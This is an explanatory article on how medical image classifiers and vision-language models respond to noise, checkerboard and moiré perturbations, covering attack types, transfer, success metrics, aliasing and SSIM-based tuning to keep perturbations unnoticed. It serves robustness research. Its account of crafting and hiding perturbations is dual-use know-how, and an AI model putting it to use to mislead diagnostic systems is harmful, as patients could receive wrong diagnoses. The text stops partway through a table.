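# Adversarial robustness of medical image classifiers and vision-language models to structured image perturbations

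## How medical AI reads an image, and what counts as an attack

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving the right output when someone alters its input to make it fail. In medical imaging, the input may be a chest radiograph or a CT slice, and the output may be a probability of pneumonia or a sentence about the lungs. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), uses the term "adversarial example" for an altered input that stays close to the original by some measure of distance but changes the model's prediction. Researchers showed in 2013 that image-recognition networks are vulnerable to such inputs.

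A structured perturbation is an image change from a family that a few words can describe, such as noise of a given strength, a grid of a given tile size or fringes of a given spacing. These changes interest medical researchers partly because scanners, screens and file transfer unintentionally produce similar distortions, which radiologists call artefacts. For instance, moiré patterns are coarse fringes that appear when two fine regular patterns overlap or when software samples a fine pattern too sparsely, but an attacker can also add them deliberately.

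### From the detector to the model

A digital radiograph is a grid of numbers, one per pixel, which display software turns into shades of grey, with bone light and air-filled lung dark. Hospitals store the grid in DICOM, the standard file format for medical imaging, which can hold far more grey levels than the 256 in an ordinary picture file. Most models take something close to an ordinary picture file as input, so the radiograph must first be converted.

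*MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) describes that conversion for one of the field's main collections. The software subtracts the image's lowest pixel value, divides by the new maximum, and converts the result to 8-bit whole numbers (0 to 255). If a file stores its greys the wrong way round, the software inverts them. It then equalises the histogram, shifting grey values so that all 256 occur about equally often, and saves the image as a JPEG, a format that discards some detail to save space. Any of these steps can alter a perturbation already in the image. Rounding removes most changes much smaller than one grey level, while equalisation spreads out grey values where many pixels cluster, so a faint pattern there can gain contrast.

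Contrast windowing spreads a chosen part of the measured range over the available grey levels. It matters most in CT, where pixel values come in Hounsfield units, a scale of tissue density. Google's *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) puts three windows into the red, green and blue channels of one image: −1024 to 1024 for the whole range, −135 to 215 for soft tissue, and 0 to 80 for brain tissue and fresh bleeding. A change of 8 units in a brain scan is nearly invisible in the widest window, where it covers one grey level, but easy to see in the narrowest, where it covers about 25.

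The last step is to shrink the image. *CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017) reduced its radiographs to 224 × 224 pixels, and *RadJEPA* (2026), a recent image encoder for chest X-rays, still takes that size. MedGemma takes 896 × 896. If a radiograph measures 2,688 pixels a side, each new pixel replaces a block of 144 old ones at the smaller size and a block of 9 at the larger. Averaging these blocks turns a checkerboard with one-pixel squares nearly flat grey at either size, but one with 50-pixel squares survives. If the software picks out single pixels instead of averaging, a fine pattern can turn into coarse moiré. The effect of a pattern therefore depends on whether the experimenter adds it to the original file or to the shrunken copy, and this is not always easy to find out from papers.

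Pixel scales also cause confusion, because the same perturbation budget has a different value on each. The budget, written ε, is the largest change allowed to any pixel. A budget of 8 grey levels on the 0–255 scale is 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1 and 0.063 on the scale from −1 to 1 that the original *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) specifies.

### Classifiers

A chest radiograph classifier gives one probability per finding. The usual example is CheXNet, a 121-layer network by Rajpurkar and colleagues that outputs 14 probabilities for findings such as pneumonia, effusion (fluid around the lung) and hernia. CheXNet is old, but *Guided Co-Attention with Adaptive Gating for Multimodal Medical Data Fusion* (2026) still starts from its trained weights. For each finding, CheXNet computes a score $z$ and converts it to a probability with the sigmoid function, $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The 14 probabilities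 need not add up to one, since a patient can have several findings at once.

The user sets a threshold, say 0.5, to turn a probability into a yes or no. A radiograph with a pneumonia score of 0.04 has a probability of 0.51 and gets the label "pneumonia". A perturbation that lowers the score by 0.08 brings the probability to 0.49, and the label flips. The same drop in score on a radiograph with a probability of 0.95 brings it to about 0.946, and the label stays the same. A flip may therefore reflect a large change in the model's output or a tiny one that crossed the threshold, and both occur in the literature. Asgari Taghanaki, Das and Hamarneh (2018), in *Vulnerability Analysis of Chest X-Ray Image Classification Against Adversarial Attacks*, searched for the smallest change that would flip each image, and after their successful attacks on the disease class the probabilities were between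 about 0.50 and 0.55.

### Models that relate images to text

A vision-language model, or VLM, relates images to text, and there are two kinds.

The matching kind compares an image with prewritten captions. For *BiomedCLIP*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained two encoders, networks that turn an input into a list of numbers, on 15 million figures and captions from scientific articles. Training moves an image's list closer to the list for its own caption and further from the lists for other captions. Cosine similarity measures this closeness. It is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as arrows, and equals 1 when they point the same way. To classify a radiograph, the user writes one caption for pneumonia and one for a normal chest, then chooses the caption with the higher similarity to the image. If the similarities are 0.31 and 0.30, a perturbation only needs to reverse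 their order to change the classification. Rewording a caption can also reverse the order without changing the image.

Vision-language models answer questions about an image in text. *LLaVA-Med* (Li, Wong et al., 2023) connects an image encoder to a language model with 7 billion parameters. The encoder divides the image into patches and produces a list of numbers for each. A linear projection (a matrix multiplication) converts these lists into the form the language model uses for tokens, its units of text. The language model then generates an answer one token at a time, based on the image tokens and the user's question. MedGemma has the same general design and uses 256 tokens for each 896 × 896 image, or one for every 56 × 56 pixels on average.

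Li and colleagues left the image encoder unchanged throughout their medical training, and Google froze MedGemma's encoder when it built version 1.5. Google has also released that encoder separately, so an attacker can study in full the component that any image perturbation must pass through. OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini models also answer questions about images, but OpenAI has not disclosed the design of the image encoder in GPT-4 or GPT-4o, as *MedGemma vs GPT-4* (2025) notes.

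A changed answer from a vision-language model is weaker evidence that a perturbation had an effect than a changed label from a classifier. Language models usually pick each token partly at random, so the same image and question can produce different answers. A number called temperature controls the degree of randomness. Google ran MedGemma 1.5 at temperature 0, which removes most of this variation, but ran the competing models at their default settings. It also noted that changing the prompt sometimes affected scores significantly. A perturbation study therefore needs to measure how often the answer changes when the image is unaltered.

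### Fixed patterns, searched patterns and optimised attacks

Anyone who tests a model with checkerboards has to choose a tile size and a contrast, and how they choose determines what the test can show. For a fixed pattern, such as noise of one strength on every image, the tester chooses the settings without trying them on the model. For a searched pattern, the tester uses the same kind of pattern but tries various settings on a model and keeps the ones that work. In an optimised attack, a program computes the perturbation, pixel by pixel or through many parameters, to change the model's output.

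An image does not always show whether a pattern is fixed or searched. *VSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2025) tested medical VLMs with noise, checkerboards and moiré overlays that look like fixed patterns. They are searched patterns, because the study chose their settings with a grid search, which tried combinations from a list and measured how much each one raised a model's vulnerability score.

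Trying many settings of a pattern and reporting the best one inflates results even when the pattern has no effect. Suppose a model's answers change on 10% of images through randomness alone, and a researcher tries 20 settings on the same ten images. Each setting will appear to flip one image on average, but if the settings behave independently, the chance that at least one of them flips three or more is about 77%. If the researcher reports only that setting's result on those images, the pattern will seem to change answers at least three times as often as chance would. Testing the chosen setting on new images removes the problem.

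Optimisation widens the gap much further, as a simplified classifier shows. Its score is a weighted sum of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 × 224 image, with weights of equal size but mixed sign. If every pixel changes by one grey level, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, all 50,176 contributions add up. If the directions are random instead, most contributions cancel, and the total is typically the size of only √50,176, or 224, contributions. The optimised change therefore moves the score 224 times as far as a typical random one, although each pixel changes by the same amount in both cases. Real networks are not weighted sums, but this is roughly why a model can classify an image correctly despite visible noise and still fail under a perturbation that nobody can see.

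Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues tested both optimised attacks and a searched pattern on 200 test radiographs, using two networks trained to separate "disease" from "no disease". Accuracy was between 0.70 and 0.73 before any attack. Attacks that followed the network's gradient (the direction in which its error grows fastest) reduced it to 0.01 or lower. The searched pattern was random noise, which a line search strengthened image by image until the label changed. It reduced accuracy to between 0.14 and 0.48, and most of the noisy images were easy to spot by eye. The 0.14 does not measure the effect of ordinary detector noise, because detectors do not adjust their noise to a network's weak point.

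A model that withstands optimised attacks is sure to withstand non-optimised patterns only if those patterns stay within the same budget and the optimiser found the worst case. Visible patterns often far exceed that budget. Sadanandan and Behzadan used noise with standard deviations of 5 to 30 grey levels, which changed many pixels by far more than a budget of 8 would allow.

Real attackers also use cruder methods. NIST describes a commercial detector of phishing web pages that had marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them, which the attackers had made by simple cropping, masking and blurring, without optimisation.

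### What the attacker knows and wants

In a white-box attack, the attacker has access to the model's internals. NIST's definition requires full knowledge of the system, including its training data, which NIST justifies on the grounds that such attacks test the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the internals but may be able to send the model images and see its outputs. NIST calls the attack score-based if the outputs include probabilities and decision-based if they include only the final label. Recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the weights.

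An attack transfers when a perturbation made to fool one model also fools another. This lets an attacker build a perturbation on a public model and try it on a closed one. When Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues moved their gradient attacks from one network to the other, accuracy fell to between 0.43 and 0.59. The drop was much smaller than in the white-box test, though a program that always answered "no disease" would have scored 0.535 on those 200 images. A perturbation can also improve the second network's accuracy, which rose from 0.70 to 0.81 on images whose contrast had been reduced to fool the first.

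An untargeted attack tries to cause any wrong output, while a targeted attack tries to cause a particular one. With only two labels, these are the same. The distinction matters when a classifier reports 14 findings, because a targeted attack might remove a collapsed lung from the reported findings and leave the other 13 answers unchanged. Against a VLM that answers questions, the target can be a whole sentence.

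### Counting the damage

The invented table below gives a classifier's probability of pneumonia for ten radiographs before and after a perturbation, with a threshold of 0.5.

| Image | Pneumonia present? | Before | After | Label flips? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.92 | 0.88 | no |
| 2 | yes | 0.81 | 0.46 | yes |
| 3 | yes | 0.64 | 0.38 | yes |
| 4 | yes | 0.55 | 0.58 | no |
| 5 | yes | 0.42 | 0.53 | yes |
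| 6 | no | 0.61 | 0.66 | no |
| 7 | no | 0.35 | 0.57 | yes |
| 8 | no | 0.28 | 0.31 | no |
| 9 | no | 0.15 | 0.12 | no |
| 10 | no | 0.07 | 0.09 | no |

Accuracy, the share of correct labels, falls from 8 in 10 to 6 in 10. Sensitivity, the share of pneumonia cases the classifier detects, falls from 4 in 5 to 3 in 5.

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen image with pneumonia gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen image without it. Of the 25 such pairs here, the classifier ranks 23 correctly before the perturbation and 18 after, so AUC falls from 0.92 to 0.72. Because AUC depends only on ranking, it can stay high even when the classifier fails badly. For example, a perturbation that halved every probability in the "before" column would leave AUC at 0.92 but reduce sensitivity to zero.

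The flip rate is the share of images whose label changes. Here it is 4 in 10, including image 5, where the perturbation corrected a mistake. The attack success rate is the share of attacked images on which the output changes as intended, and it depends on which images the researcher counts. If the aim is to make correct labels wrong, the attack succeeds on 3 of the 8 images that were originally labeled correctly, or 37.5%. As a share of all ten images, the rate is 30%. If the aim is to hide pneumonia that the classifier had detected, the attack succeeds on 2 of 4 images, or 50%. All three rates fairly describe the same ten images, so a success rate is hard to interpret without its denominator.

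### The datasets and their labels

Most experiments draw on three public collections. ChestX-ray14, from the US National Institutes of Health, holds 112,120 frontal radiographs of 30,805 patients. Software extracted the labels for 14 diseases from the radiologists' reports. *CheXpert* (2019) introduced 224,316 radiographs of 65,240 patients. Its labels cover 14 observations and include an "uncertain" value, and five radiologists labelled its test set of 500 studies by consensus. MIMIC-CXR holds 377,110 images from a Boston hospital and the written reports.

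Automatic labels are an unreliable standard of truth. In the training part of MIMIC-CXR, Johnson and colleagues counted 15,769 studies positive for pneumonia and 17,789 uncertain. How researchers treat the uncertain studies can greatly affect a model's score. MedGemma 1.5 has an average F1 score (a measure that combines sensitivity with the share of positive calls that are right) of 89.5% on a MIMIC-CXR test set that has radiologist-checked labels and excludes missing and uncertain ones. It scores 41.5% on another MIMIC-CXR test set, which treats missing and uncertain labels as negative. The two sets also contain different images, so the labels may not explain the whole gap, but the gap is larger than many of the drops that perturbation studies attribute to an attack. The flip rate has other faults, but it avoids this problem because it needs no labels.

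## How noise, checkerboard and moiré patterns are made

Spatial frequency measures how fine a pattern is by counting its cycles from light to dark and back across the image. One cycle across a radiograph makes one broad light band and one broad dark band, while 100 cycles make thin stripes. An image 224 pixels wide can hold at most 112 cycles, because each cycle needs at least one light pixel and one dark one. Every pattern, even random noise, is a sum of waves of different frequencies and directions, and the Fourier transform calculates the strength of each wave.

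### Gaussian noise

To add Gaussian noise, software draws a separate random number for each pixel from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and adds it to the pixel's value:

$$x'_{ij} = x_{ij} + n_{ij}, \qquad n_{ij} \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

The noisy pixel values are then rounded and clipped to the range 0 to 255. Each pixel's noise is independent of its neighbours', so the noise has the same average strength at every frequency, as *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) shows. Photographs have most of their strength at low frequencies, so the noise is mainly visible as fine grain.

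In VSF-Med, Sadanandan and Behzadan used six noise strengths, with σ at 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 grey levels. About 11% of pixels change by more than 8 levels at the weakest setting, and about 79% at the strongest. Clipping also brightens a black background, because its pixels cannot get any darker. At σ = 30, the background's average rises by about 12 levels.

Shrinking an image weakens its noise. Reducing it from 2,688 to 224 pixels per side by averaging combines 144 old pixels into each new one, which divides the noise's standard deviation by 12. A standard deviation of 30 levels in the original file becomes 2.5 levels in the model's input.

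Sadanandan and Behzadan intended the noise to simulate sensor noise and compression artefacts, but they acknowledged that a single noise pattern may not represent other corruptions. Real detector noise depends on the number of X-ray photons that arrive. The count typically varies by 10% in a pixel that receives 100 photons on average, and by 1% in one that receives 10,000. Fewer photons pass through the spine than through the lungs, so the relative noise is worse behind the spine. Blur in the detector also makes neighbouring pixels vary together. JPEG errors differ from Gaussian noise too, because they follow blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and gather around sharp edges.

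### Checkerboards and grey tiles

Researchers use the word "checkerboard" for two different operations. One adds a faint board to the image, making alternate squares lighter and darker by an amount $A$:

$$x'_{ij} = x_{ij} + A\,(-1)^{\lfloor i/t \rfloor + \lfloor j/t \rfloor}$$

Here $t$ is the width of a square in pixels, and the brackets mean rounding down. If $A$ is small, the anatomy stays visible underneath. The other operation covers parts of the image with grey tiles, and opaque tiles completely remove the image information beneath them.

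VSF-Med belongs to the second group. It places mid-grey patches of 32 × 32 pixels over the image, either one at a random position or a grid across the whole image. If a model misses a small nodule because a patch hides it, that is a different failure from misreading visible anatomy, since a radiologist given the same image would miss the nodule too.

A patch of fixed size covers a smaller share of a larger image. A 32 × 32-pixel patch covers 2% of a 224 × 224 image but 0.014% of a 2,688 × 2,688 radiograph. The altered tiles of a checkerboard spanning the whole image cover about half of it at either size.

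A checkerboard repeats every two squares, so 32-pixel squares on a 224-pixel image give 3.5 cycles horizontally and vertically. For a board added to the image, about two-thirds of the energy (the squared strength) is in two diagonal waves at that frequency. The rest is in finer waves at odd multiples of it, which make the edges sharp. One-pixel squares give 112 cycles in each direction, the most the image can hold.

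### Blended gratings

A grating is a set of parallel stripes, and a sinusoidal grating has stripes that fade smoothly into each other. To make synthetic moiré, software computes one or more gratings and blends them into the radiograph at an opacity α. With a single grating $g$ of $f$ cycles across an image of width $W$, a standard way to write this is

$$x'_{ij} = (1-\alpha)\,x_{ij} + \alpha\,g_{ij}, \qquad g_{ij} = 127.5\left[1 + \sin\frac{2\pi f j}{W}\right]$$

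Blending adds stripes and also fades the radiograph. At α = 0.1, the stripes vary by up to 13 grey levels above and below their mean, and the radiograph keeps 90% of its contrast. At α = 0.5, they vary by up to 64 levels, and the radiograph keeps only half its contrast. A changed answer at the higher setting could therefore come from the lost contrast rather than the stripes, so a careful test would include a control image blended with plain grey.

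Sadanandan and Behzadan used gratings of 0.5 to 2 cycles per image, at α from 0.1 to 0.5. At 2 cycles, the image has two light bands and two dark ones, each a quarter of its width. At half a cycle, it has a single gradual change in brightness, which looks more like uneven exposure than the fine fringes usually called moiré. The study's appendix, however, describes the overlay as a test of "high-frequency interference". If the printed units are right, the study's moiré results measure how models respond to gradual shading.

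VSF-Med also draws 5 to 20 white arrows at random positions. It either hides data in each pixel's least significant bit, which changes the pixel by at most one grey level, or displays those bits as a black-and-white image. The settings for all these patterns came from a grid search that also applied a limit on structural similarity, a score of how alike two images are.

The table compares the patterns on an image 224 pixels wide. Its last row is a worked example from the section on aliasing below.

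| Pattern | Main frequencies, in cycles across the image |
|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | all frequencies, evenly |
| Added checkerboard, 1-pixel squares | 112 |
| Added checkerboard, 32-pixel squares | 3.5 and its odd multiples |
| VSF-Med gratings | 0.5 to 2 |
| Grating of 480 cycles, shrunk without filtering | 32 |

### Beating

Real moiré needs two regular patterns. Suppose one transparent sheet has a grating of 100 cycles, and a second sheet laid over it has a grating of 104 cycles across the same width. At the left edge the dark lines coincide, and light passes through the gaps between them. Further along, the lines of the second grating shift relative to the first until they cover its gaps and block most of the light. Across the whole width the second grating gains four cycles, so the lines align again four times and the viewer sees four broad fringes that neither sheet contains.

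The arithmetic follows from the way stacked sheets multiply the light that passes through them. If each sheet transmits between none and all of the light, the product is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1+\cos 2\pi 100x)\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}(1+\cos 2\pi 104x) = \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{8}\cos 2\pi 4x + \text{waves of 100, 104 and 204 cycles}$$

where $x$ runs from 0 to 1 across the image. The 4-cycle wave takes the local average brightness from 1/8 to 3/8 and back. It is really present in the result, so it survives if a blur or a reduction in size removes the fine lines.

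If software adds the two gratings together instead, the sum also seems to pulse four times, because the stripes are strong where the gratings are in step and weak where they are not. But the sum contains only waves of 100 and 104 cycles, so its average brightness is the same everywhere, and a blur that removes those waves leaves flat grey. Two synthetic overlays can therefore look alike at full size but become quite different images once software shrinks them for a model.

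The angle between the patterns also affects the moiré fringes. *A Study of Grid Artifacts Formation and Elimination in Computed Radiographic Images* (Lin, Lee and colleagues, 2006) showed that rotating one set of lines by 2 degrees can rotate the fringes by 24 degrees.

### Aliasing

Moiré also appears with only one grating, if software samples it too sparsely. The pixel grid then acts as the second regular pattern.

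Keeping every seventh pixel shrinks an image from 1,568 pixels wide to 224. If the original contains a grating of 480 cycles, the grating goes through 480/224 cycles, or two and one-seventh, between one kept pixel and the next. The two whole cycles return the brightness to where it started, so the kept pixels record only the extra one-seventh of a cycle. Over 224 pixels, these sevenths add up to 32 cycles. The small image therefore shows a clean grating of 32 cycles, with no sign that the original had 480.

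This effect is called aliasing. The false frequency is the difference between the true frequency and the nearest whole multiple of the sampling rate, here 480 − 2 × 224 = 32. A grating of 450 cycles would appear as 2 broad bands, and one of 448 would become uniform grey. Aliasing cannot occur if the sampling rate is more than twice the highest frequency in the image, which is called the Nyquist condition.

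Filtering before shrinking prevents the false pattern. Removing everything above 112 cycles eliminates the 480-cycle grating and leaves the small image flat. Averaging each block of seven pixels is cruder and leaves about 8% of the contrast. A grating that swung 30 grey levels in the original would still produce a 32-cycle pattern of about 2 levels, too faint for most viewers to notice.

Fringes can also appear when sampling is adequate. Amidror (2015), in *Sub-Nyquist artefacts and sampling moiré effects*, analysed gratings whose frequency is close to a simple fraction of the sampling rate, such as a half or a third. For example, a grating of 110 cycles across 224 pixels satisfies the Nyquist condition, but the pixels fall on its peaks in some places and miss them in others, so its contrast fades in and out. The Fourier transform of such an image shows no low-frequency wave, whereas the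 transform of true sampling moiré does. A slow fringe on a screen is therefore weak evidence that the model's input contains a low-frequency wave.

### Where these patterns arise in radiography

Moiré in radiographs usually comes from the anti-scatter grid, a plate of thin lead strips between the patient and the detector. The strips absorb many of the X-rays that scatter inside the body, which would otherwise reach the detector at odd angles and fog the image. The strips also cast shadows, which form a regular pattern of fine lines if the grid stays still during the exposure.

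Lin and colleagues described how grid lines alias in computed radiography, where a laser scans an exposed plate to produce the digital image. In a chest radiograph of a patient with pneumonia, the grid had 3.3 lines per millimetre and the reader sampled the plate at 5.8 pixels per millimetre. At that rate it can record at most 2.9 lines per millimetre, so the grid lines aliased to 5.8 − 3.3, or about 2.5 lines per millimetre. Across the image's 2,048-pixel width, this makes roughly 880 cycles, whereas VSF-Med's gratings have at most 2.

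In their other example, an image of a test object for mammography, sampling was adequate because the grid had 4 lines per millimetre and the reader's limit was just under 4.4. The lines were still easy to see, and strong moiré appeared when Lin and colleagues reduced the image's width from 3,062 to 540 pixels to fit a screen. The same thing can happen when software shrinks a radiograph for a model without filtering it first, so artefacts can enter both at the reader and during resizing.

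Radiographers can try to prevent this with a grid that moves during the exposure, which blurs its own shadows, or with a finer grid, which leaves fainter ones. Lin and colleagues point out that neither guarantees a clean image and that a finer grid can mean a higher radiation dose. In *Reduction of a Grid Moiré Pattern*, Yoon (2007) instead tried matching the grid's frequency to the detector's. The fringes grew broader as the two frequencies got closer and disappeared at an exact match, as the 448-cycle grating does above. Software can also remove the lines afterwards, because they occupy a narrow band of frequencies. Lin and colleagues located this band from the grid's specification and the pixel spacing in the DICOM file, then filtered it out.

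Clinicians still see grid lines in some images. *Medical physics 3.0 versus 1.0* describes a June 2015 complaint from a radiologist at MD Anderson, an American cancer centre, about very prominent grid lines on a digital radiograph. Staff thought faulty detector calibration was a likely cause. We would need to know how often this happens to judge how much moiré is likely to appear in a medical model's inputs, and one complaint can't tell us that.

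Photographs of screens are another source of moiré, for instance when a doctor sends a colleague a phone picture of a radiograph. *Moiré Attack (MA)* (Niu, Guo and Wang, 2021) explains that the pattern appears when the grid of coloured subpixels on the screen overlaps with the grid of the colour filter on the camera's sensor, and builds an optimised attack from this effect. Outside medicine, Tariq, Tariq and Woo (2024), in *Exploring the Impact of Moire Pattern on Deepfake Detectors*, played 316 real and fake videos on a monitor and filmed them with a phone. Detectors that usually score above 90% on the original videos averaged 68% at best on the filmed ones. Filming also changes focus, colour and compression, and the experiment did not separate these from moiré, so how much of the drop moiré caused is unknown.

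### Which frequencies disturb image networks

Much of the early evidence on frequency comes from tests in 2018 and 2019 on classifiers of everyday photographs. Yin and colleagues added one wave at a time to test images and recorded the error rate for each frequency and direction. They gave every wave the same total strength, so only frequency and direction varied. In the tests on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, that strength typically changes each pixel of a 224 × 224 image by about 18 grey levels, which is plainly visible.

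A network with ordinary training made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. The worst waves found by search reduced its accuracy from 76% to below 30% at this strength and to below 10% at a somewhat higher strength, although a person could still recognise the images.

Yin and colleagues then trained networks on noisy images, which moved the weakness to other frequencies. On a benchmark of small photographs with artificial corruptions, noise training raised accuracy under shot noise (a simulation of random photon counts) from 68% to 92%, but lowered it under artificial fog from 90% to 72% and under reduced contrast from 82% to 57%. Noise is strong at high frequencies, while fog and contrast changes act mostly on low ones, so the networks seem to have learned to ignore fine detail and rely more on coarse shading.

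However, the arrangement of the waves that make up a pattern evidently matters as well as their strength. When Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same frequency content as fog, it got worse at recognising images in fog. In the densest fog its accuracy was 46%, against 74% for the ordinary network.

In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) found that the frequencies a network is sensitive to depend on its training data, training method and design. VSF-Med's low-frequency gratings fall in the range where the ordinary network was least sensitive, but it is far from certain that medical models behave the same way, so a radiograph model's sensitivity needs to be measured separately.

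Single waves are a narrow test, and Co, de Maupeou and Muñoz-González (2018), in *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks*, tried richer patterns. Procedural noise is a family of textures that film and game studios generate from a few settings. To make Perlin noise, software places random slopes at the points of a coarse grid and interpolates smoothly between them, then adds finer copies of the result. Co and colleagues passed the sum $S$ through a sine function, $\sin(2\pi\phi S)$, which turns soft clouds into winding bands. A larger φ gives thinner bands. Gabor noise consists of many small striped patches at random positions, each with the form

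$$e^{-\pi r^2/w^2}\,\cos\frac{2\pi u}{\lambda}$$

Here $r$ is the distance from the centre of the patch, and $u$ is the distance from the centre measured at right angles to the stripes. The first factor fades the patch out towards its edges, and $w$ sets the patch's size. The second factor produces stripes spaced λ apart.

They generated 1,000 Gabor noise patterns and 1,000 Perlin noise patterns with random settings, changing no pixel by more than 16 grey levels, and added each pattern to the same 5,000 ImageNet photographs. They also tested random noise that moved every pixel by the full 16 levels, up or down. The Inception v3 network mislabelled 22% of the unaltered photographs. The median error was 27% with random noise, 49% with Gabor noise and 58% with Perlin noise. Random noise caused far fewer errors even though it changed every pixel by the maximum amount, so the structure of the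 patterns must account for most of the difference.

The study's higher error rates involve a search over many patterns. The best single Perlin pattern brought the error on Inception v3 to 73%, but Co and colleagues found that 94% of photographs were misclassified with at least one of the 1,000 Perlin patterns. For random noise, the error was 27% with a typical pattern, and 47% of photographs were misclassified with at least one of 10,000 patterns.

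*Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks to Gabor Noise* (Co, Muñoz-González and Lupu, 2019), a companion paper on Gabor noise alone, lowered the budget to 12 grey levels and measured the flip rate instead of the error rate. The median Gabor pattern flipped 35% of labels on Inception v3 and 56% on VGG-19, an older network, compared with 13% and 21% for random noise. Some photographs changed label under nearly every pattern, and others under almost none.

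In the 2018 experiments, Gabor noise did more damage when its stripes were broad, whereas Perlin noise did more damage to ordinarily trained networks when its bands were thin. A network trained on gradient attacks was more vulnerable to broad bands of both kinds of procedural noise. Co and colleagues suspected that the patterns exploit a network's first layers, whose filters often look like small striped patches. Developers often reuse those layers when they adapt a photograph classifier to a new task. CheXNet, for example, was trained starting from ImageNet weights. Co and colleagues warned that the weakness could carry over to such adapted models, but left the extent of it for later work.

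## How a perturbation is tuned to escape notice

A search for an effective pattern may try thousands of candidates, too many for a radiologist to inspect. Researchers therefore use a program to score how closely each altered image matches the original, and they discard candidates that differ by more than a set limit. The simplest scores measure how much the pixel values have changed.

### Measuring the size of a change

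Let δ be the change to an image, so that $\delta_{ij}$ is the altered value of a pixel minus its original value. The perturbation budget ε limits the largest single change, which mathematicians call the L∞ norm:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_{i,j}|\delta_{ij}| \le \varepsilon$$

A Euclidean limit, or L2 limit, applies instead to the total change, with larger changes counting for more:

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_{i,j}\delta_{ij}^2}$$

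A limit on the largest pixel change and a limit on Euclidean distance permit different perturbations. If every pixel of a 224 × 224 image moves up or down by 8 grey levels, the largest change is 8 and the Euclidean distance is 8 × 224, or 1,792. If a single black pixel turns white, both measures are 255. A limit of 8 on the largest change therefore allows only the first perturbation, while a Euclidean limit of 300 allows only the second.

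The peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, starts from the mean squared error (MSE), which is the average of the squared pixel changes. For 8-bit images,

$$\text{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

in decibels, and a higher value means a closer match. Moving every pixel by 8 levels gives 30 dB, and moving every pixel by 2 levels gives 42 dB. For images of one size, PSNR is just the Euclidean distance on another scale, so the two always rank a set of perturbations identically.

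None of these numbers depends on where in the image the changes fall. *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2020) therefore used a control that shuffled an attack's pixel changes into random positions, keeping the size of the perturbation but destroying its arrangement. The arrangement matters a great deal to a human viewer, though. *Image Quality Assessment* (Wang, Bovik and colleagues, 2004) distorted a photograph of a boat in five ways, each with a mean squared error of 210 (about 25 dB). The blurred and heavily compressed versions look much worse than the one that is only brighter.

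### The structural similarity index, term by term

Wang and colleagues proposed the structural similarity index, SSIM, to capture this difference. They assumed that human vision is good at extracting structure from a scene and less concerned with overall brightness and contrast. The index compares the two images window by window. In the usual version the window is 11 × 11 pixels, with most weight at its centre. For a window $x$ in the original and the same window $y$ in the altered image,

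$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{2\mu_x\mu_y + C_1}{\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1}\cdot\frac{2\sigma_x\sigma_y + C_2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2}\cdot\frac{\sigma_{xy}+C_2/2}{\sigma_x\sigma_y+C_2/2}$$

The first fraction compares brightness, where μ is the average pixel value in the window. It equals 1 if the averages match and falls as their ratio moves away from 1. A drop of 13 grey levels therefore lowers the fraction only slightly in a mid-grey window (to 0.994 when the average goes from 128 to 115) but much more in a dark one (to 0.63 when it goes from 20 to 7).

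The second fraction compares contrast in the same way, with σ as the standard deviation of the pixel values.

The third fraction compares structure. The covariance $\sigma_{xy}$ measures how much the pixels in the two windows rise and fall together. Without the constants, this fraction would be the correlation coefficient, which is 1 if the two patterns match, 0 if they are unrelated and negative if one is an inverted copy of the other.

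The constants keep the fractions stable in windows that are black or perfectly flat, where they would otherwise involve division by something close to zero. Their standard values for 8-bit images are $C_1 = (0.01 \times 255)^2 \approx 6.5$ and $C_2 = (0.03 \times 255)^2 \approx 58.5$. With these values the second and third fractions combine into a shorter one:

$$\frac{2\sigma_{xy}+C_2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2}$$

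The program then averages the result over all windows to get one score for the image.

### Noise and shading under the same limit

A worked example shows how differently the index scores two of the patterns from the previous section. The figures are calculated from the formula, not measured on real radiographs. The example uses a patch of mid-grey tissue with a mean of 128 and a standard deviation of 10, so its variance is 100.

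Independent noise with a standard deviation of 5 leaves the mean where it was, so the brightness fraction is 1. The covariance stays at 100, since the noise has nothing to do with the tissue, and the variance of the altered patch rises to 100 + 25. The score is

$$\frac{2\times100+58.5}{100+125+58.5} = \frac{258.5}{283.5} \approx 0.91$$

Noise with a standard deviation of 10 gives 258.5/358.5, or about 0.72. If the patch is flat, the covariance is zero, so even noise of 5 gives only 58.5/83.5, or about 0.70.

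Blending a slow grating into the textured patch at an opacity of 0.1 leaves each pixel with 90% of its value where the grating is black. The mean falls to 115.2, the standard deviation to 9 and the covariance to 90. The brightness fraction is 0.994 and the combined fraction is 0.996, so the score is about 0.99. The score is about the same where the grating is white.

The table extends the example to other settings and textures. For shading, it lists the lowest score, which occurs in the darkest band, calculated as if the grating were constant within a window.

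| Perturbation | Flat patch | Standard deviation 10 | Standard deviation 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, σ = 5 | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Noise, σ = 10 | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| Noise, σ = 20 | 0.13 | 0.39 | 0.82 |
| Noise, σ = 30 | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
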